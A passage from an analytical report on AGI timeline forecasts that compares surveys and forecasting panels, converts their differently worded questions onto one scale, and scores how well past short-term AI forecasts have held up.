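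With Greenblatt's unweighted shares, the degree is slightly worthwhile. The student gives up the 15% of importance that falls before 2029 and increases the 45% that falls between 2029 and 2036 by 40%, a gain of 18%. After weighting for leverage, the student gives up 44% and gains only about 17%. The leverage figures come from a rough adaptation of a 2024 staff survey on a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. But the degree stops being worthwhile if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, so the multiplier of three could be far too high without changing the answer.

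The example is less convincing about the student because it assumes they would be as useful in the first month of an entry-level job as in later years. Many new staff spend much of their first two years learning. If the student would too, skipping the degree gains less than the table implies.

Another difficulty is that the probabilities keep changing. In 2025, Redwood Research roughly halved its estimate of the chance of full automation within three years, which had been around 25%. In early 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate for full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to 26%, which lowers the break-even leverage from almost six times to under three. He described his guesses as unstable and said he had moved towards later dates again in the week before he published. Such changes are a bigger problem for a ministry than for a researcher who can switch projects, because a ministry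 cannot easily reopen a ten-year programme it has closed.

### Work that takes years to pay off

Fields, institutions and skilled people all take years to develop. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes launching Giving What We Can with the philosopher William MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek their advice.

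These are successes that Ord picked, and many new organisations fail. But even ordinary growth can add up over several years. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would be about two to six times as large. Other groups will probably grow too, though, so each extra researcher may matter less by then.

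Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book. He allows about five years for planning it, finding a publisher, writing it and waiting for it to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI by then at one in five, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. He almost did not write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He now counts it among the best things he has done.

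Greenblatt could accept this calculation and still advise against the book, because the author could spend the five years on quicker work. If leverage were the same in every period, the book would only have to do 1.25 times as much good as the quicker work when AGI comes late to match its expected value. But if the quicker work does four times as much good when AGI comes early as when it comes late, its expected value is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. A book that does the same amount of good as the quicker work when AGI comes late has an expected value of only 0.8, so it would have to do more than twice as much good in that case to be the better choice.

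Some books would pass that test. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He also accepts that fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account.

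A later arrival would also happen in a different world. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one change of president, and different companies may lead AI if an investment bubble has burst. Export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry, or unemployment may have made voters much keener on regulation. AI itself can also change a lot in that time, since large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote.

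Greenblatt sees this uncertainty as a reason to work on early arrival, because it is clearer what to plan for. Ord sees it as a reason to look for plans that would not work today and to rely less on the people now in charge. These responses are compatible, because detailed plans are best for early arrival, while late arrival calls for resources that can adapt, such as trained people and a healthy research field.

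In a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Ord advised putting more effort into growth, self-improvement and setting a good course over the next decade. That decade is over, and someone who followed the advice should now have more people and knowledge to put into direct work. A shift towards planning for early arrival is therefore easier to justify than it was in 2014.

### What happens if the date passes

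Acting on an early date can do harm if the date is wrong. Ord worries that by 2035, people working on catastrophic AI risk may have lost much of their influence because the changes they warned about had not come, even though they would still need that influence. He therefore advises people to be less willing to say things now that would discredit them if AGI came late, and less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments.

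Greenblatt expects early-focused work to do little harm of this kind, but the leverage it needs depends heavily on whether he is right. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of early arrival, early-focused work needed more than twice the leverage of late-focused work. If a failed warning did harm equal to half the good late-focused work would have done, early-focused work would need more than six times the leverage. Quiet technical research probably needs close to the lower figure, and a public campaign built around one year needs closer to the higher one. A campaign that gives probabilities risks less harm if AGI arrives late.

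Planning for early arrival can also hurt the people who do it. One reader of *Broad Timelines* pointed out that a college student can give up a career to stop superintelligence only once, and so needs to choose the right moment. Another reader objected that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify racing ahead. The companies' argument is that if AGI is coming soon anyway, a careful company should be at the front, but a company that gets there helps bring the date closer.

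The mood among people who follow AI can also change faster than a person can change careers. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes researching a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened. Opinion reversed as he was finishing it. By July he had moved his own estimate earlier by about a year, a much smaller change than the swing in mood. He thought full automation of AI research was plausible in 2028, but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

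Wiblin also expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030, because the AI industry will by then be using a large share of the chips and memory that factories can make. If AGI hasn't arrived by that point, it could still be a long way off. This strengthens the case for planning for early arrival, because more of the danger falls in the next few years. But it also favors slow projects, which would have more time to produce results if AGI doesn't arrive in those years.

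### Governments and specialists

Ord strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival. But he thinks specialists in AI risk are already hedging heavily, and may even have started betting on early arrival. He suspects that they undervalue work that takes five years or more.

Two groups with the same forecast can still need opposite advice, because how much extra work achieves depends on what others are already doing. In a ministry with no plan for AGI before 2030, the first few officials assigned to work on one could achieve a great deal. A safety organisation whose entire staff is preparing for the next two years might gain more by training students.

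Ord says he doesn't know how the field as a whole divides its effort, and tlevin, who favours more emphasis on early arrival, is not sure that the current division is far from right. Large funders could find out how effort is divided by asking the groups they support how many staff work on projects that will take more than five years to produce results.

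## Do the estimates answer the same question?

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters were asked different questions, and planners can remove some of that spread without deciding whom to trust. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, HLMI). When asked about every occupation instead (full automation of labour, FAOL), they gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later.

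### Fifty-six years apart in one survey

The gap between the estimates for tasks and occupations has appeared in all four rounds. It was 75 years in 2016, just over a century in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in the latest round. It ought to be small, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. AI Impacts chose at random who answered which question, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of researchers.

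In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the 2023 answers hard to believe because they seemed to imply that people would have such machines for generations without being able to automate every job, even with AI doing the AI research for much of that time.

AI Impacts tells respondents to both questions to ignore adoption, so slow adoption should not explain the difference between the answers. The survey defines FAOL as the point when machines *could be built* to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, instead describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction. Still, anyone who cites 2098 as the date when human work ends is misreading the survey.

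Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who reported the 2023 round, say they don't know what explains the gap. One difference they point to between the questions is that only the HLMI question asks people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. That assumption should make the HLMI date earlier, but it could explain a gap of half a century only if respondents thought such a disruption quite likely.

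The other difference is what people read first. Before estimating when FAOL would arrive, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. This seems the more promising explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by leaving out those questions for half of the FAOL group. According to Portfolio, the organisers were still unsure of the cause after the fourth round, though they think definitions and wording may contribute.

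Two other results from 2023 suggest that the FAOL estimate is the outlier. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. Extending that progress at a steady rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Respondents also gave a median 60% chance that machines *vastly* better than humans at all professions would exist within thirty years of HLMI. That should be harder to achieve than FAOL, which only requires machines to be better and cheaper, yet the FAOL date came 69 years after the HLMI date.

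Planners therefore have good reason to give HLMI more weight, but not to ignore FAOL. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) calls its own headline date biased because the date leaves out the FAOL answers.

The wording matters much less for estimates of early arrival. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of only ten years. Which question they answered therefore matters less to an official preparing for an unlikely early arrival than to one planning around the median.

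### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Half of the respondents give years for fixed probabilities, and the other half give probabilities for fixed years. Both forms measure the same belief, so they should produce about the same date.

The estimates don't all answer the same question. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who were asked for years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away (2040), while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away (2057). The second form of the question also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, so it depends partly on AI Impacts' decision to split its sample evenly.

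This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The fall was probably still real, because AI Impacts used both forms in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

Nobody has shown which form of the question comes closer to what researchers believe, but the difference affects comparisons with other sources. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks its members for the year when they expect AGI, so the closest comparison in the 2023 survey is 2040, not 2047. On that comparison, LEAP's experts expect AGI about ten years later than the surveyed researchers do, instead of three.

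### What LEAP asks its panellists to predict

The Forecasting Research Institute wants to score LEAP's members for accuracy. To score a forecast of "rapid progress", someone has to decide later whether progress was rapid, and for some questions the institute leaves that decision to the panel. This makes it possible to score the forecasts but also makes them easy to misread, as happened with the 23% figure for rapid AI progress by 2030 in the institute's 2025 report.

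*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) quotes the survey question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario. The survey's report presented these predicted vote shares as probabilities until Bouchard and the blogger titotal objected.

An example adapted from titotal's shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say it did, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to say it did anyway. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, but the most likely share is 20%. She could reasonably answer with either number. She could also answer 23% if she misread the question, as one superforecaster later admitted doing. We therefore can't infer from the panel's 23% what probability its members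 had in mind.

The AGI question from spring 2026 is better in this respect because it asks for a probability, the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. However, panellists might take years to accept that AGI has arrived, or might agree too soon, though an error of a year or two hardly matters for a date as distant as 2050. The institute has planned LEAP's surveys only through 2028, so anyone who answers "2050" also has to guess who will be voting then.

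The threshold could matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute sets the threshold for AGI at a 90th-percentile professional in the main text of its post, but a footnote describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is much harder than beating a very good one, so a panellist with the footnote in mind would give a later date. Panellists probably saw the fuller definition in the footnote, but people who quote the 2050 date should say which definition they mean.

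### Turning a conditional date into an unconditional one

LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, and the median expert gives a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the quartile probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75% by the remaining 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

If the chance rises in a straight line between the last two figures, it reaches 50% halfway between them, in about 2057. The same method gives the other quartiles.

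| Chance of AGI | Date if AGI arrives before 2100 | Date overall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | About 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | About 2057 |
| 75% | 2065 | About 2091 |

The early date hardly changes, but the late one moves by a quarter of a century. No 90% date exists before 2100, because the total chance by then is only 80%. The straight line is a simplification, and if the yearly chance is already falling after 2050, as in most forecasts, the overall median comes slightly earlier than 2057.

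A more serious problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians across many people, and medians do not strictly multiply. Suppose a panel has three members:

- Ana gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100, but if it comes, only a 20% chance of coming by 2050. Her overall chance by 2050 is 19%.
- Ben gives 80% and 50%, which makes 40%.
- Carla gives 30% and 60%, which makes 18%. She thinks today's methods will either succeed soon or fail for a long time.

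The median first answer is 80% and the median second answer is 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three overall chances are 18%, 19% and 40%, so their median is 19%. The shortcut works if the people who are surest of AGI this century also expect it soonest. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median. Until it does, the late 2050s are a reasonable but rough estimate of LEAP's overall median.

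### Forecasts that leave out a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's November dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows development by much. On that condition, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. LEAP's 80% has no such condition, so its panellists should already have allowed for pauses and new laws.

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no slowdown. A planner can remove that condition by estimating the chance of a slowdown and the chance of a SAR if one happens. Suppose the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the planner thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The planner would then consider a SAR by the end of 2027 slightly less likely than not, even while fully accepting the technical forecast.

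Which forecast to use depends on the decision being made. A legislator deciding whether to vote for a slowdown needs the forecast that assumes no slowdown, because it describes what the vote could change. A school board has no influence over AI companies, so it needs the overall forecast, which accounts for the chance of a slowdown. If it used the no-slowdown dates, it would be planning as if every attempt to slow AI will fail.

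AI Impacts' condition that science continues without major negative disruption is less clear. A war that destroyed chip factories would surely count as a disruption, but a treaty limiting AI training might not. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted, so nobody can convert the HLMI date exactly to match a forecast that assumes no slowdown.

### Capability, release and use

A SAR counts as soon as it exists, even if it never leaves the company that built it, while LEAP's AGI must also be on sale at a limited cost. A company may have a system for months before selling it, so two people who agree completely about the technology could give different dates for the two milestones.

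Forecasts of when AI will be widely used are later still. Portfolio reports that LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. That figure could be right whether or not AGI exists by then, so it isn't good evidence that the experts are sceptical about AGI.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a median estimate of ten years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is less than three years, but no 75% figure, because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of adoption obsolete by then.

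Regulation accounts for nearly all the probability Alexander gives to a delay of more than ten years. He also thinks the delay could be short, because a sufficiently capable AI could install and run itself, whereas businesses were slow to adopt computers partly because they needed specialists to do that work. His median for the time from AGI to AI that is clearly smarter than top human geniuses is four years, so he expects superhuman AI to arrive before ordinary AGI has finished spreading, in which case adoption statistics would give poor warning of it.

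### Putting a SAR and AGI on one scale

The planner can compare a SAR forecast with an AGI forecast after estimating the time between the two milestones. That time needs its own probability distribution, because nobody knows how quickly an AI that is excellent at AI research would lead to one that can do other professional work and is for sale.

The table uses invented numbers to show the method. Each row is a possible date for a SAR and each column is a possible gap, with probabilities in brackets. In each cell, the AGI date is the SAR date plus the gap, and its probability is the row's probability times the column's.

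| | 1 year later (40%) | 3 years later (20%) | 10 years later (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR in 2027 (40%) | 2028: 16% | 2030: 8% | 2037: 16% |
| SAR in 2029 (30%) | 2030: 12% | 2032: 6% | 2039: 12% |
| SAR in 2035 (30%) | 2036: 12% | 2038: 6% | 2045: 12% |

Adding up the cells, starting from the earliest date, gives a 36% chance of AGI by 2030, 42% by 2032 and 54% by 2036, so the median is 2036. Just adding the median gap of three years to the median SAR date of 2029 would give 2032, four years too early. With full distributions, a computer can combine the two by drawing a SAR date and a gap at random, adding them and repeating this thousands of times.

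Another planner might accept the same SAR dates but expect shorter gaps, with a 70% chance of one year, 20% of three and 10% of ten. This planner would put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 57%. The two planners' medians for AGI are six years apart, although they agree about when a SAR will arrive.

There is little evidence about such gaps. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, so soon after a SAR, which implies that it considers a gap of months quite possible. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected slower progress between later milestones. They gave a median chance of only 10% that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI.

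The table also treats the SAR date and the gap as independent, which they probably aren't. Alexander notes that some causes of a late AGI, such as a shortage of computing power, could also slow the step from AGI to superhuman AI. If some causes of a late SAR also slow the step from SAR to AGI, late SAR dates should come with longer gaps, and the range of AGI dates will be wider than the table shows.

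### Checks before combining two estimates

Averaging two forecasts makes sense only if they are about the same event. Before combining them, a planner should check the following:

- **Threshold.** Compare the tasks, the human standard, any cost limit and whether robotics is included. If the thresholds differ, add a distribution for the gap.
- **Stage.** Find out whether the date is for a working system, a product on sale, widespread use or other people's agreement that AGI exists.
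- **Conditions.** Put both forecasts under the same assumptions about slowdowns and disruption, and include the chance that the event never happens.
- **Statistic.** Compare medians with medians, and don't mix them with most likely years, such as the 2027 of Kokotajlo and colleagues.
- **Type of answer.** Check that a percentage is a probability and not an expected share of votes, and whether respondents supplied years or probabilities.
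- **Range.** Get at least the quartiles. Nobody can convert a lone median properly, because the conversion depends on how the rest of the probability is spread.

If two forecasts answer different questions and neither can be converted to match the other, showing them side by side is better than averaging them. For example, the average of 2042 and 2098 is 2070, which was not the answer to any question in AI Impacts' survey.

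### How much disagreement is left

The medians discussed so far run from 2027 for a SAR to 2098 for FAOL, a spread of 71 years. Using HLMI instead of FAOL cuts the spread by 48 years, because the latest median is then LEAP's 2050. But converting forecasts carefully can also move them further apart. LEAP's median goes from 2050 to about 2057 once it includes the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

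The AI Futures Project's forecast is still far from LEAP's after generous allowances. It gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Assuming again a 30% chance of a slowdown, which this time rules out such an early arrival, lowers that to about 25–45%. Allowing five more years for companies to release the system, for its cost to fall and for LEAP's panel to agree that it is AGI gives at least a 25–45% chance of LEAP's AGI by the end of 2032, without counting any futures in which TED-AI arrives after 2027. LEAP's experts gave about 20% by 2039.

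On a common scale, the AI Futures Project's median would probably fall in the early 2030s and LEAP's in the late 2050s. The difference in questions therefore explains more than half of the original 71-year gap, but about 25 years of disagreement remain. Some of that remains because LEAP's panellists had not seen METR's report on Anthropic when they answered.

People also disagree when they answer the same question at the same time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

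Even people who use nearly the same model can disagree. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model and keeps its assumption of no slowdown. The adapted version separates two parts of research judgement: knowing which small experiments will still work at large scale, and knowing whether a better test score means a more useful system. It predicts TED-AI in June 2027 if AI improves at both as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if AI improves at the second only a sixth as fast. This is one person's model, but it shows that changing a single assumption can move the date by 20 months when the milestone and conditions stay the same.

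That assumption is related to the dispute over whether benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work, as Naam argues they do. He and the AI Futures Project disagree about what AI can do today as well as when AGI will arrive. Better measurements of real research work could settle much of the disagreement about today's AI within a year or two, whereas nobody can check a forecast for 2050 until much later.

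## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but the people who disagree about AGI timelines have also made short-term forecasts, and some of those can now be checked. Most of these forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. They were more accurate about the wider economy, where they expected little visible change by now.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

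The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants made their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
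|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each of these results was unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Perhaps experts tend to expect quick progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

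The two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### Todd's comparison

Todd also scored forecasts by the public, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
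| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
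| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panellist missed by more than he did. The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. He may still prove too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

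The time-horizon forecast began to look too low unusually quickly. When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled human 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

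Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had improved faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. On the curve that benchmarks tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal large ones later. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts had improved.

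### A problem that researchers expected to last until 2054

The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 made the largest apparent miss. Their median date was about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing unsolved maths problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Todd, who counts as an optimist, had given only a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027.

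On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved the problem. The company published a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

The claim is still unverified. The Clay institute said within days that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that it would not rush its review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, though a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times'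 *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Even if this proof fails, 2054 looks far too late. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times reports that the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. It is debatable whether this counts as AI solving the problem, because Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* also reports that five physicists accepted an OpenAI proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, though the second half remains open.

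Researchers had made a similar mistake before. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. 80,000 Hours thinks AI may have done this in 2023, and certainly had by 2024.

### People who follow AI closely

The 421 participants in a public survey for 2025 were a very different group. They came mainly through the newsletter and posts of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had worked in AI for only a few years or not at all, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the year-end results.

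| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
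| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, and it was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026. But they expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned and more than three times the public concern that pollsters found.

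The organisers caused a small part of the revenue error by supplying an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have brought it to only about $19 billion.

Ajeya Cotra finished third in this survey. Reviewing her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and had forecast only $17 billion in revenue. The three AI Futures Project staff who predicted under their own names also did well, finishing 10th, 16th and 41st (Kokotajlo) out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

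### How *AI 2027* has scored

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. Its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

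The 65% depends on how the group averaged its results. Taking the 15 predictions one by one gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. The group preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate the score.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which would include the slow result on SWE-bench. They said their biggest error was in forecasting the public's interest in AI. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

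METR's November report changed the assessment again. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, the acceleration caused by AI itself is five months ahead of the scenario. In February this was one of the measures furthest behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Because the measure moved so far in nine months, it is a weak basis for judging anyone's forecasts.

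### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have expected too much more often than any other group, but Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have done well by allowing six to 18 months for whatever a leader promised within six. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a date that is now close. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave that prediction about a 6% chance. He will probably be right, since Anthropic staff told METR this autumn that AI was still helping them mainly as an assistant.

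Todd's allowance for waits up to three times as long as forecast might not hold over longer periods. Applying it to Amodei's February 2025 forecast of 2026 or 2027 gives a date between 2026 and late 2033, which leaves a planner with most of the original uncertainty.

Astral Codex Ten highly praises Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts for the next five years, but notes that he expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not come. He also expected American chip export controls later than they came, and thought AI would take three years longer than it did to master the board game Diplomacy.

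Predictions of small economic effects have held up best. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. He reports no large effect on GDP or employment so far. This counts against anyone who expected mass unemployment by now, but it doesn't help much in choosing between early and late dates for AGI. Todd predicted the small economic effects correctly while also thinking there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

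### What this says about AGI dates

The superforecasters, who underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the AI experts did, also expected AGI later. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would say so by 2050. Hadshar reports 9% and 46% for the AI experts, though only five of them answered. The superforecasters' larger misses on benchmarks don't prove that their AGI dates are also too late.

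But counting the misses separately overstates the evidence, because better language models raised all four AI scores in the tournament together. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities each group gave them. That comes to about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If we count the four as a single surprise and use each group's average probability, the evidence favours the experts by only 2.5 to 1. Todd's results have the same problem, since much of what he scored depended on whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue.

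The questions also favour what AI does well, because questions that can be settled quickly and clearly tend to be about tasks with quick, clear answers. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's problems are tidy and give fast feedback, unlike research in a company with millions of lines of code. Forecasting is another example. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two. The institute's July 2026 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* seems to support Cowen. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards short-range topics with plenty of data, while the longer-range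 questions that need more judgement are still unresolved.

Many of the scorers were grading their own forecasts. Todd chose which of his forecasts to compare, and some came from an article that he says was never meant as a formal forecast. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. Scott Alexander, who praised Kokotajlo's record, co-wrote *AI 2027* with him. An outsider might have picked different questions. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and both Todd and the AI Futures Project reported results that embarrassed them.

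The 2025 survey is the most direct test of whether people who expect AGI sooner make more accurate short-run forecasts, and it found no link. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Because 90% of participants expected HLMI by 2040, the survey mostly compared short timelines with very short ones. The 2022 tournament also found no link between accuracy on near-term questions and views about risks to humanity by 2100.

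A person can also forecast benchmarks accurately and still expect AGI late. Ege Erdil, who has long timelines, disagrees with Lifland less about how fast scores will rise than about how strongly those scores indicate progress toward AGI. Benchmark results cannot settle that disagreement, and a year or two of good forecasts cannot show that someone understands obstacles that may only appear late in AGI development.

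Short-run results are more informative when a forecaster has derived the distant date from something measurable. In 2020 Cotra built a model that estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need and when someone could afford it, and it put even odds on such AI by 2050. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review by Alexander, who found the model nearly right about spending and the price of computing. But the model assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to less than a fourfold gain, and 200% to a 243-fold gain. Anyone who learned this could correct that one number and rerun the model, which isn't possible with a survey answer of "2050". By 2022 Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040.

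Forecasters' measured tendency to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks is a reason to move the slower forecasts of AGI earlier, but the data don't establish by how much. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than three years too late, because he expected a wait of over four years and the actual wait was about 13 months. Taking three years off the LEAP experts' median of 2050 gives 2047, while shortening their 24-year wait in the same proportion as Todd's, to a quarter, gives 2032. We can't tell from the record which correction is better, and both assume that a maths benchmark is a guide to AGI.

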